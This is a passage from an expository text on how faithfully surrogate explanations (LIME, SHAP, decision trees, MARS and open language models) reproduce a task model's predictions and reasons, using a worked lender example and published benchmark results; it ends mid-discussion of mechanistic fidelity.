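minimise: disagreement + λ × number of conditions

where λ is the price of a condition. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that researchers use both forms for linear regression, some capping the number of features and others charging for each one.

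The two forms can give different answers. If the penalty per condition is below 7.5 percentage points of agreement, it selects the surrogate with three conditions. Between 7.5 and 12.5 points it selects the one with two, and above 12.5 points it selects "reject everyone". No penalty selects the guarantor surrogate, although it is on the frontier. The first condition adds 10 points of agreement and the second adds 15, so whenever the first adds more than the penalty, the second does too. A developer who wants the best single condition has to impose a cap. A cap also seems more natural when the limit is external, as when a letter has room for one reason.

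Raising the cap on a surrogate's size never lowers the best possible fidelity, because all the smaller surrogates are still allowed. But a fitting method can end up finding a less faithful surrogate under the higher cap. In *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026), some surrogates did best at a small size and matched the task model less well on new inputs as their size budget grew.

Extra length is also no help if the surrogate can't ask the right questions. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study decision trees that use a fixed set of yes-or-no questions. They measure complexity by depth, the largest number of questions the tree asks about any input. For a task model with two possible outputs and a set of questions that is simple in a technical sense (bounded VC dimension), they prove that exactly one of three cases holds:

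- For some population, even the deepest trees can't get beyond a certain agreement rate.
- Trees can get arbitrarily close to full agreement on every population, but no limit on their depth holds for all populations.
- A single fixed depth is enough for any agreement rate on any population.

Suppose a model outputs "yes" for points inside a circle. If the tree can test only a point's height, it can't separate points at the same height, so the first case holds. If it can test which side of any straight line a point is on, it can approximate the circle with a polygon, but the polygon needs more and more sides as the inputs get concentrated closer to the circle's edge, which is the second case. If no inputs fall in a thin ring just outside the circle, one polygon is good enough for every population.

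The lender's model also belongs to the third case, since a tree of depth at most three copies it exactly. Surprisingly, the theorem shows that if any formula limits the depth needed for each agreement rate, however fast that limit grows, then a constant limit exists too. The constant can still be so large that the tree is far too big for a person to read, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the tree.

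### Narrowing the surrogate to a neighbourhood

A local surrogate has fewer distinctions to make. An exact surrogate for the lender's whole model needs three conditions, but one that covers only applicants without a guarantor needs two, and one that covers only applicants with a guarantor needs none. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe this as giving up coverage to improve the frontier between fidelity and complexity. They tested it on diabetes data by using logistic regressions as surrogates in neighbourhoods of different sizes. As the neighbourhoods shrank, agreement with the task model generally rose, and the surrogates tended to use fewer features.

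A simple surrogate usually matches the model better in a narrower region, but not always, because a narrow region can contain the part of the model that is hardest to approximate. Suppose the surrogate can use no conditions, so it must give every applicant the same answer. The best such surrogate for all applicants agrees with the lender 67.5% of the time. Among people with a high income and no guarantor, the best one agrees only 50% of the time, because the lender's decision for this group depends on debt, and half of them have low debt.

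A firmer guarantee exists for *worst-case error*, the largest gap between surrogate and task model on any input. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that for surrogates of a given complexity, the smallest achievable worst-case error in a neighbourhood is never greater than the smallest achievable over all inputs. This is because the best global surrogate can also be used locally, and its largest error in the neighbourhood can't exceed its largest error anywhere.

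Rao also tries to show how much shorter a local explanation can be than a global one. For a task model whose output changes smoothly, one crude global surrogate divides the inputs into a grid and gives one output per cell. With ten steps per feature, the grid has 1,000 cells for three features and ten billion for ten. He claims a local explanation avoids this growth. His proof works if the neighbourhood is so small that a single constant output is accurate enough. For larger neighbourhoods, he assumes that a short program can return the right value for every cell without storing the values, which is not true in general. The grid also gives only an upper limit on the length a global explanation needs, since a weighted sum of ten features can be written without listing ten billion cells.

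Making an explanation more local means it applies to fewer cases. In the extreme, the neighbourhood contains only the input itself, and the surrogate is a constant that repeats the task model's output, which is perfectly faithful but gives the reader no new information.

Different neighbourhoods can also support opposite statements about the same feature. In another experiment, Poyiadzi and colleagues used logistic regression to imitate a neural network around one fixed point. The first feature's weight was positive in the largest neighbourhood and negative in smaller ones. They recommend looking at a range of neighbourhood sizes instead of trusting one. This shows readers which conclusions depend on the size, but gives them more to read.

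Local explanations also don't automatically combine into an account of the whole model. The lender's two local surrogates do, but only for a reader who knows which applicants each one covers. That requires the guarantor condition, so the combined account includes all three conditions again. For more complex models, the set of local explanations can become very large. Bressan and colleagues raise this objection to building a global account from local rules, since it would require the union of the rules for every input, and there may be infinitely many.

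Choosing rules for their joint coverage helps. For a model of reoffending made of 400 trees, a random Anchors rule covered 4.8% of people on average, but ten short rules chosen this way covered about 50%. That still leaves about half the people without an explanation. Two rules with different predictions can also apply to the same person. Ribeiro and colleagues think this is unlikely because each rule is so precise, and they suggest warning the user if it happens.

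### Explanations shorter than the model

Rao's main result applies to every kind of surrogate. He measures the complexity of a function g by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(g), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. His Complexity Gap Theorem states that if

K(g) < K(f) − c

then the surrogate g gives a different output from the task model f on at least one input. Here c is a constant that depends on the programming language and not on the two models.

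Suppose, for contradiction, that g matched f on every input. The shortest program for g would then also compute f. But that program is shorter than K(f), which is by definition the length of the shortest program for f. So g must differ from f on at least one input.

This argument applies beyond AI and follows almost directly from the meaning of "shortest". Even better methods cannot produce a surrogate that is right about every input and shorter than the shortest exact description of the model.

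The theorem applies to the function a model computes, not the size of the model. If a neural network with thousands of weights learned to copy the lender's decisions exactly, three conditions would still be enough to describe its behaviour. Some techniques compress models without changing their behaviour, which is consistent with the theorem until they reach the shortest description. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so when a surrogate makes errors, the developer usually can't tell whether a better one of the same length exists.

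Length in bits is also an imperfect measure of how simple an explanation is for people. Rao treats it as the minimum mental effort needed to understand a function, but a very short program can be harder to understand than a longer explanation in familiar terms.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees only that the surrogate is wrong on at least one input. A similar argument gives a rough minimum for the number of errors. Anyone who has the surrogate and a list of its errors can reconstruct a yes-or-no task model exactly, so the list must be long enough to make up the difference in length between the surrogate and the model's shortest description. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible inputs, and it takes 20 bits to name one. A surrogate that is 10,000 bits shorter than the model's shortest description must therefore be wrong on at least about 500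 inputs, which is only 0.05% of the total.

At the other extreme, Rao considers a model whose output for each input was decided by a coin toss. He argues that even a surrogate almost as long as the full table of outputs would almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. His proof works only for surrogates up to about 18% of the table's length, but any readable surrogate is far shorter than that. For 20 features, the same reasoning shows that a 1,000-bit surrogate would almost certainly match the model on less than 52% of inputs, barely better than guessing. Trained models are useful because their outputs follow patterns, so most of them should be much easier to imitate than a random model, though the theorem does not show how much easier.

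Rao's lower bound on the worst-case error also gives little information about the size of the errors, because it is just the smallest possible change to a single output. If a model reports probabilities to two decimal places, the bound is 0.01. If its outputs can be any real number, there is no smallest change, so the bound is zero.

Whether the errors matter depends on which inputs they affect. The Burden of Proof's *The Explainability Trilemma*, a newsletter article on AI assurance, gives the example of a model that reads retinal scans. A simpler explanation might differ from the model only for physically impossible combinations of measurements. Its average error would then be zero, because inputs that never occur don't count towards the average. Rao's claim that a shorter explanation must also have some average error is therefore wrong in such cases.

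The article adds that this protection lasts only as long as the inputs stay the same. If no applicants had guarantors, the income-and-debt surrogate would always be right. If the lender then advertised a guarantor scheme and applicants with guarantors began to apply, the surrogate would start to make errors, even though neither model had changed.

Rao also argues that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error all at once. The Burden of Proof presents this as a strict choice of two out of three. The mathematics doesn't support a claim that strong. Rao proves that the error is greater than zero. He then asserts that it stops being negligible as models become more complex, but his lower bound doesn't grow with complexity. For some models, a short explanation may well have negligible error. A developer can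 also avoid the error by using a readable model to make the decisions, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends when the stakes are high.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that takes the quality of the model into account and applies even to explanations of single inputs. They call an explanation completely faithful if one can calculate from it the probability that the model gives to every possible output. Leaving out small terms, their inequality for an input x and its correct output y is

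(model's surprise at y) + (length of explanation) ≥ (length of the shortest description of y given x)

The surprise is −log Q(y | x), where Q(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y, so a good model has low surprise. The inequality holds because the explanation provides the probabilities, and a code about as long as the surprise then identifies y. The explanation and the code together describe y, so their combined length can't be less than that of its shortest description. If the correct outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, a completely faithful explanation has to be long.

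This is a serious limit for models that write long texts or generate images. It hardly affects the lender, because its output for each applicant is a single yes or no, and "approve" is already a completely faithful explanation in this sense. Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations for future work. They conclude that developers should give up on complete faithfulness for complex systems and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

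## Benchmark tests of agreement with a model's predictions

Since at least the 1990s, researchers have measured fidelity on held-out data, meaning inputs not used to fit the surrogate. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, which turns a neural network into a decision tree. Ordinary tree-learning programs have only a handful of training cases left for choosing each question near the bottom of a tree. TREPAN generates new cases that would reach that point in the tree and labels them with the network's predictions, so at least 1,000 cases inform every question. It first extends the tree where the most disagreement with the network remains, and Craven and Shavlik stopped it at 15 questions.

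| Task | Agreement of extracted tree with network | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of extracted tree | Accuracy of tree trained directly on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| Promoters in DNA | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

The extracted trees predicted real outcomes better than trees trained directly on the data in all four tasks, although the difference for promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene starts) could be due to chance. The extracted trees also contained fewer questions. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees had 10 on average, compared with 155 for the standard program's. But TREPAN's questions can be harder to read, because they may take the form "do at least three of these five conditions hold?" Craven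 and Shavlik judged readability by counting questions and symbols, without asking anyone to read the trees. They also gave no baseline for the agreement rates.

### Errors close to the explained input

TREPAN's trees had to approximate the model's predictions across the whole dataset. Anyone testing a local surrogate also has to choose how far from the explained input to measure agreement. In the first of three experiments, Burger trained a neural network to distinguish two interlocking crescents of points. He then picked 50 inputs where the network was almost undecided, with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51, and fitted a logistic regression around each one.

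| Distance from explained input | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Skill relative to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.79 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.74 |

Overall disagreement was only half the disagreement near the explained input, because so few test points were close to it. At the explained input itself, the surrogate's probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. The network's output at these inputs was almost evenly split between the two classes, so an error of that size wrongly suggests a clear prediction for one class. Fitting the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its decisions made almost no difference.

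Burger tested the surrogates under difficult conditions. He chose inputs on the boundary between the two classes, and his perturbations had a standard deviation of 1 in a dataset only about three units wide. Each "local" surrogate therefore had to cover much of the input space. Halving the spread would have put about 16% of the test points within 0.3 of the explained input, and the surrogates would probably have fitted better there. The experiment doesn't show how common such large errors are for ordinary inputs.

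### Impossible perturbations and unstable reasons

Burger's second experiment examined the perturbations without fitting any surrogates. He used the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. For each of 250 people, he made 5,000 altered copies by adding Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to five numerical features. About 73% of the copies contained an impossible value, usually a negative capital gain or a negative capital loss.

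This happens because, when a person has no capital gains or losses, noise pushes each value below zero half the time, so at least one is negative in three quarters of the copies. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. When Burger instead drew samples from the 150 most similar real records, none broke the constraints.

With LIME's own sampling and a different set of features that left out capital gains and losses, only 0.2% of the perturbations were physically impossible, so the 73% is not a failure rate for LIME. However, a detector that compared the perturbations with real records flagged 36% of them as unusual, against 10% of records of real people it had not seen before.

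Burger points out that unusual perturbations don't prove that a surrogate is inaccurate. His third experiment tested how explanations change as feature combinations become less realistic. He used LIME's procedure to explain a 100-tree random forest's predictions for 250 people. He first fitted each surrogate to samples of similar real records. He then shuffled the values of some features among those samples, which kept each value realistic but changed the combinations. He measured disagreement by comparing the surrogate with the forest on the 50 most similar people in the held-out data.

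| Samples used for fitting | Squared disagreement | Explanations with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Real combinations | 0.00642 | (reference) |
| Real combinations, drawn again | 0.00642 | 8.0% |
| Numerical features shuffled | 0.00641 | 16.4% |
| Categorical features shuffled | 0.00658 | 17.6% |
| All features shuffled | 0.00656 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own perturbations | 0.01718 | 90.0% |

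Shuffling all the features changed the top-ranked feature for one person in five, while disagreement rose by only about 2%. The agreement scores therefore give almost no reason to prefer one explanation over the other, even though the two rank different features first for these people. Some of the changes are sampling noise, since redrawing the samples changed the top feature for 8% of people. Others may be swaps between features that carry similar information, such as marital status and family relationship.

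LIME's own perturbations did much worse on both measures. They differ from the other samples in several ways, including how widely they spread, so Burger does not attribute the gap to any single cause. The test inputs were also records of real people close to the explained person, which favors surrogates fitted to similar real records.

### More flexible surrogates

If a linear surrogate fits badly, a developer can try a nonlinear one. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* tests a surrogate built from hinges, which are lines that change slope at some value. For example, each weekly working hour above 40 might add two points to a prediction, while hours below 40 make no difference. The fitting method, multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), adds up several hinges and can also multiply hinges for different features.

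The researchers compared the MARS surrogate with LIME and LEMON, both of which use linear surrogates. LEMON draws its samples directly from the chosen neighbourhood instead of reweighting distant ones. Across five datasets, three types of task model and six neighbourhood sizes, the MARS surrogate's root-mean-square error was on average 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's.

The MARS surrogate used LEMON's sampling method, so the 32% figure is the better estimate of how much the hinges help. LEMON's error was already 47% lower than LIME's, so better sampling reduced error more than the flexible surrogate did. Better sampling also left the explanation just as readable, because LEMON's surrogate is still linear.

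Some of the remaining errors were large. For a neural network trained on credit data, at LIME's default neighbourhood size, the error was 0.65 for LIME, 0.32 for LEMON and 0.31 for MARS. An error of 31 percentage points in a probability could easily turn a rejection into an approval. For the network trained on breast cancer data, LEMON had a lower error than MARS at the same neighbourhood size (0.23 against 0.29).

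The paper describes MARS as about as interpretable as linear regression. To produce an explanation, the method combines all the hinges for a feature into one score, which is easy to read but no longer shows where the slope changes. A reader who sees only the scores therefore doesn't see the more faithful model that the error figures apply to.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* takes a different approach. An ordinary decision tree sends each input down one branch at every question. A neural decision tree softens the questions, so an input near a threshold goes partly down both branches, and the fitting procedure can then adjust all the thresholds together. The researchers used such trees to explain neural networks with four hidden layers, and measured fidelity by R² on perturbed inputs. These are five of their eight datasets:

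| Dataset | Linear surrogate | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree beat LIME's usual linear surrogate on all eight datasets except Ames Housing, but on California Housing an ordinary tree provides most of the improvement. GLIME, which keeps a linear surrogate but changes the sampling, beat the neural tree on breast cancer (0.825) and Ames Housing (0.913), so a more complex surrogate is not always the best way to raise fidelity.

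Neural trees take more computation, and their explanations can vary more. When the researchers repeatedly explained the same prediction on the digits data, using new perturbations each time, the explanations had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the linear surrogate. They suggest that this variation increases the chance of finding a more faithful explanation. That may help a developer who runs the method many times, but not an applicant who receives one explanation.

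They also argue that a neural tree stays readable because a person can follow the path from its first question to a final answer. But with soft questions, several final answers contribute to each prediction, so one path is only part of the calculation. Neither the MARS paper nor the neural tree paper reports a test with readers, so the loss of readability remains unmeasured.

### Matching a network without its advantage

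Jackson Eshbaugh's *Faithful to What?* (2025, revised 2026) uses a *linearity score* to measure how closely a linear surrogate matches a network. The score is the R² between the network's outputs and the surrogate's, so a score of 1 means the network behaves exactly like a weighted sum of its inputs.

One of Eshbaugh's networks, which predicted people's medical insurance costs, had a linearity score of 0.92. The network had an R² of 0.87 against the real costs, compared with 0.78 for a linear regression trained directly on those costs and 0.67 for the surrogate.

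Part of this result is unavoidable, because a linear surrogate can't predict better than the best linear model of the data. Any advantage a network has over that model comes from non-linear behaviour, which a linear surrogate can't reproduce. TREPAN's trees could beat trees trained on the data because tree-learning programs usually don't find the best possible tree, especially when they have few training cases.

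The drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is harder to explain. If both linear models were exact best fits for the test population, the network's errors would have to be mostly linear. A linear correction would then raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98, and training seems unlikely to have missed such an easy improvement. Differences between the training and test samples, or imperfect fitting, probably account for some of the drop. The paper gives no margin of error for this dataset.

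Eshbaugh also trained a network to predict house values in California, using only the middle 80% of the income range. He then tested the network and its surrogate on that range and on the lowest and highest tenths. The linearity score, which measures fidelity, was about 0.65 in both the middle and highest ranges, even though the surrogate was much less accurate than the network in the middle range and slightly more accurate in the highest. In the middle range, the network's error was 0.52 and the surrogate's was 0.20 higher. In the highest range, the network's error was 0.93 and the surrogate's was 0.09 lower.

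Defenders of surrogates can reply that a surrogate should describe the model rather than the world. An applicant who wants to know why a lender's model rejected her needs a surrogate that matches the model, even if the model is wrong. Eshbaugh accepts that faithful surrogates are informative about a model's behaviour. His criticism applies to using them to learn about the data, for example to find out what drives medical costs.

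The reply is convincing for the applicant, but it doesn't cover every question about a model. A linear surrogate can't explain why the network predicts better than linear regression, because it leaves out the nonlinear behavior that gives the network its advantage.

### Differences between groups of people

An average can also hide that a surrogate describes a model better for some people than for others. Suppose half of the lender's applicants belong to group A, where 20% have a guarantor, and half to group B, where nobody does. The income-and-debt surrogate still agrees with the lender on 92.5% of applicants overall, but on 85% of group A and 100% of group B. The lender approves 40% of group A and 25% of group B, while the surrogate approves 25% of both, so anyone who used the surrogate to check for unequal treatment would find none.

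Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* that a surrogate misstates the difference between two groups' approval rates by the difference between its average errors for those groups. Wrong approvals and wrong rejections count in opposite directions, so a surrogate can misstate the difference in approval rates even when it agrees with the model equally often for both groups. For example, if it wrongly rejects 5% of one group and wrongly approves 5% of the other, it agrees with the model on 95% of each group but misstates the difference by ten percentage points.

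They then measured such gaps in four datasets, on income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. The largest gap was in LIME explanations of a neural network that predicted who would pass the bar exam, where fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. In the intensive care data, the corresponding gap by sex was only 0.8 points. When the task model was a logistic regression, which a linear surrogate can approximate more easily, LIME's gap from the average was at most 2 points in every dataset. Average fidelity was above 85% throughout, so the averages did not reveal the larger gaps.

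The researchers also tested SHAP, a popular attribution method. It had no fidelity gap when it used all the features, because its scores then add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers restricted it to fewer features, and LIME's gaps also grew as its explanations became shorter. Simplifying an explanation may therefore make it less faithful for some groups than for others.

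Gathering equal amounts of data from each group does not reliably close the gaps between groups. The worst-served group was not always the smallest, and balancing the groups used to fit surrogate trees mostly failed. Refitting LIME with extra weight on the inputs it had got wrong worked better, narrowing the gaps for neural networks in three of the four datasets, but gaps of one or two points remained.

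The team also simulated how the gaps would affect decisions made using explanations. The estimated difference in decision quality was about one percentage point, according to MIT News' *In bias we trust?* (2022). In the article, Krzysztof Gajos, a Harvard computer scientist who was not involved, says such small differences can add up to life-changing effects.

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of differences in LIME's fidelity between groups. They generated artificial data with two groups and varied one property at a time. When one group was scarce in the training data, the difference in fidelity was at most 1.6 points. When the same feature affected the outcome differently in the two groups, the difference reached 27.6 points for a neural network trained without the group label and 5.9 points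 for one trained with it. For logistic regression it stayed below 0.6 points.

A likely reason is that the network learned a pattern for one group that was too complicated for a linear surrogate to reproduce. Leaving out the group label did not always widen the gaps. In the Adult data, networks trained without gender had slightly smaller gaps than those trained with it.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found a related cause in explanations written by language models. The language models made errors when certain feature values occurred, regardless of the person's group, but those values were more common in some groups. Similarly, the lender's surrogate makes the same mistake about everyone who has a guarantor but not both a high income and low debt, and all of those people happen to be in group A.

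Gaps also appear when the groups' data differ only in gender. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested six attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, on five language models. Some of their datasets consisted of paired sentences that were identical except for words such as "he" and "she". Across all datasets, models and quality measures, 72% of 5,040 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference between the genders. The differences persisted in models that the researchers trained from scratch on balanced pairs.

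The 72% figure does not measure the size of the differences. In 55% of the comparisons, the effect reached 0.2 standard deviations, which the researchers called considerable but statisticians usually call small. The researchers measured how predictions changed when they removed or masked important words, and how complex and robust the explanations were. They did not measure how often a surrogate agreed with the model, so their study supports the broader claim that explanation quality can differ by gender but does not estimate fidelity gaps for surrogates.

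### What a held-out test can settle

Agreement on held-out inputs can put a statistical limit on how often a surrogate and the task model disagree. If they agree on 300 randomly chosen applicants, the developer can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 1% of the population sampled. The limit is much looser for small groups. If 10% of applicants have a guarantor, the sample will include only about 30 of them, and agreement on all 30 would show with the same confidence only that the disagreement rate in that group is below about 10%.

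A larger sample solves that problem, but it can't separate two explanations that agree on every real applicant. Suppose all the lender's applicants with guarantors are under 25 and all the others are 25 or older. "Approve people under 25" and "approve people with a guarantor" would get the same score on any held-out sample, although only the second is part of the lender's rule.

A developer could tell the explanations apart by running the model on an invented 40-year-old applicant with a guarantor. No such person has ever applied, and Burger's detector might flag the combination as unusual. But an applicant who wants to know whether finding a guarantor would help needs an explanation that gets this case right.

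## Tests of agreement with a model's reasons

The age rule and the guarantor rule agree on every real applicant, but a surrogate can also match a model closely for the wrong reason when the features are less strongly linked. Suppose a model's output depends only on a person's income, and a linear surrogate uses only the value of their house. If the two features have a correlation of 0.95, the surrogate can reach an R² of 0.90 (0.95 squared).

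*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) notes that surrogates with different designs, such as tree ensembles and kernel methods, can be equally accurate while relying on different features. Surrogates of the same type can also vary, and *φ-Table* (2025) recommends reporting both a surrogate's fidelity and how stable its weights are under resampling.

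A model's "reason" can mean a feature that its output depends on, as when a lender's model would have rejected an applicant if she had no guarantor. It can also mean a step in the model's calculation, such as checking for a guarantor before looking at income. Running the model on new inputs can settle a disagreement about what the output depends on, but not one about the steps, because two programs can multiply numbers by different methods and always get the same answer.

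### Comparing the most important features

In *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) call agreement on decisions *external fidelity* and agreement on how the model reaches them *internal fidelity*. They credit the distinction to Messalas, Kanellopoulos and Makris (2019), who introduced a test called Top j Similarity in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability with Shapley Values*.

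One test uses Shapley values to compare the surrogate with the task model. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to a prediction over all the orders in which one could reveal the features. SHAP estimates these values. The evaluator calculates them for both models on the same input, lists the j highest-ranked features for each model, and checks how far the lists overlap. DFKI describes the typical score as the average overlap across inputs.

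These are the Shapley values for an applicant with a guarantor, a high income and low debt, under the lender's model and the income-and-debt surrogate:

| Feature | Lender's model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 0.375 | 0 |
| High income | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Low debt | 0.15 | 0.375 |

Both models approve her, so the agreement rate counts her as a match. But the surrogate doesn't use the most important feature in the lender's model, and the two models' top-two lists share only one feature. The overlap is 50% for everyone with a guarantor and 100% for everyone else, for an average of 95%. This average is even higher than the surrogate's agreement rate of 92.5%, so it also hides the guarantor problem.

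The score also depends on j. With j = 3, the lender's surrogate would always score 100%, because there are only three features. Two random lists of five features out of ten share half their entries on average, so an overlap of 50% would be no better than chance.

*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* uses a score that penalises mistakes near the top of the ranking more heavily than those near the bottom. It also notes that SHAP's need for thousands of model runs per input is a practical obstacle, since engineers often build a surrogate of a simulation because each run takes so much computation.

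Shapley values don't always reveal a wrong reason. Some methods of calculating them use only combinations of features that occur in the data, and these methods would give identical values for the age rule and the guarantor rule. Methods that combine features freely can distinguish the two rules, but only by using invented applicants.

DFKI's catalogue also lists an alternative that compares counterfactuals. For an applicant with a high income, heavy debt and no guarantor, reducing the debt is the only way to get approval from the surrogate. The lender's model would also approve the applicant if they found a guarantor.

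### Tests on models whose workings are known

Comparing attributions is only as reliable as the attributions themselves. To get a firmer standard, Velmurugan and colleagues trained decision trees on six datasets and treated the features on an input's path through the tree as the correct answer. They then tested LIME and SHAP with two scores:

recall = share of the features on the path that the explanation ranks highly

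precision = share of the features the explanation ranks highly that are on the path

| Dataset | Features | LIME recall | SHAP recall | LIME precision | SHAP precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Bike rentals | 12 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| House prices | 13 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Student results | 58 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
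| Income | 104 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

LIME missed more relevant features than SHAP on the two datasets with the most features. The researchers averaged ten explanations per input, but they still attribute the difference to LIME's random sampling, which becomes less stable as the number of features grows.

The recall scores are less impressive when compared with those of a random list. To calculate recall, the researchers took as many top features as there were questions on the tree's longest path, or two-thirds of all features if that path was too long. For bike rentals, this gives about eight of the twelve features, so a random list would have a recall of about 67%. They calculated precision from a much shorter list. When they used the same list for both scores, precision fell in every case, and SHAP had the better combined score on all six datasets.

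Two trees can also make the same decision for everyone by different paths, so a tree's path is only one possible standard for judging an explanation. One tree for the lender's model could check for a guarantor first and approve an applicant with all three traits after that single check. Another could start with income and debt and approve her without checking for a guarantor. LIME has access only to a model's outputs, so it can't produce explanations that match both paths.

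Velmurugan and colleagues next explained XGBoost models, which add up the outputs of many trees and so have no single path to check an explanation against. They identified the range of values that was relevant according to each explanation, then changed the important features to values within that range and just outside it. The output should stay the same for values within the range and change for those just outside it.

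In the three classification tasks, changing an input within the stated range usually did not change the output, with scores of 0.67 to 0.98 for LIME and 0.90 to 1.00 for SHAP. But moving outside the range changed the output by only 11% to 50% on average for LIME, and 1% to 12% for SHAP. The researchers therefore warn against assuming that leaving the stated range would reverse the decision. In the three tasks of predicting a number, the output never changed, probably because the alterations were too small to send an input down a different branch. Both methods therefore got a perfect score for changes within the range and zero for changes outside it, as almost any explanation would have.

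*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) used decision trees to check fidelity metrics rather than explanations. The trees predicted a number from images of circles, squares and crosses, and each explanation gave importance scores to the pixels on the tree's path. Because the explanations came directly from the trees, the researchers considered them perfect and expected every metric to give them a perfect score. They tested four metrics that alter parts of an image and compare the change in output with the importance scores. They ran each metric on 2,000 images with a black background and 2,000 with a textured one.

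| Metric | Expected score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics is reliable enough for real use. But the metrics may have fallen short partly because of how the study defined a perfect score. It weighted each pixel by how well the question about it sorted the training images, which may differ from the pixel's effect on the output for one image. Region Perturbation is based on the size of the change in output, so its maximum depends on the model and the image. Features can also be redundant. If the lender's applicant has all three traits, she is still approved when any one of them is removed, so a metric that removes one feature at a time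 would show no effect for any of them.

The difference between the backgrounds is harder to dismiss, because the researchers derived both sets of explanations in the same way. Faithfulness Correlation still fell from 0.79 on the black background to 0.30 on the textured one. A blacked-out patch looks normal on a black background, but on a textured one it creates an image unlike any the tree has learned from. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) randomised parts of a perfect explanation and also found metrics that failed when the correct answer was known, so the problem isn't confined to decision trees.

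### When an open language model stands in for a closed one

Users of a closed language model such as GPT-4o can see its outputs but not its internals. Many researchers therefore study an open model and hope their findings apply to the closed one. They do not fit the open model to the closed one, so it is a good surrogate only if the two happen to work alike. In the June 2026 paper *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta measured how similarly open and closed models work.

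They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, each containing a passage and a true-or-false question about it. For each prompt they calculated

log-odds = log P(true) − log P(false)

which is zero if the model is undecided and strongly positive if it is confident that the answer is "true". They then deleted one sentence at a time from the passage, the question or the instructions, and calculated

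attribution of a sentence = log-odds with the sentence − log-odds without it

Outsiders can calculate both quantities for any model whose owner releases the probabilities of the most likely next words. The owners of the Claude and GPT-5 models don't release these, so the researchers had to leave those models out.

Chlenski and colleagues compared two models using r², the squared correlation between their values. Unlike R², r² is unaffected by differences in scale, so a surrogate whose log-odds were always half the target's would score 1. They proposed a hierarchy of tests: *prediction fidelity* compares log-odds, *attribution fidelity* compares the effects of deletions, and *mechanistic fidelity* compares what happens inside the models, which requires access to the internals of both.

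| Level | What is compared | Median r², all 55 pairs | Median r², 10 open pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds | 0.718 | 0.650 |
| Attribution | Effect of each deletion on the log-odds | 0.451 | 0.399 |
| Mechanistic | Size of the internal change | n/a | 0.843 |
| Mechanistic | Direction of the internal change | n/a | 0.201 |
| Mechanistic | Attention to each sentence | n/a | 0.904 |

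Attribution fidelity varied widely around its median, from 0.031 to 0.826, and was highest for two versions of Llama 70B. Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in every BoolQ pair, and in 360 of 385 comparisons when the researchers added other benchmarks and deletions of single words. For single words on BoolQ, attribution fidelity was only 0.168.

The mechanistic results show why agreement between internals can mislead. The effect of a deletion is the product of three factors:

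attribution = size of the internal change × alignment with the true–false direction × a constant for the model

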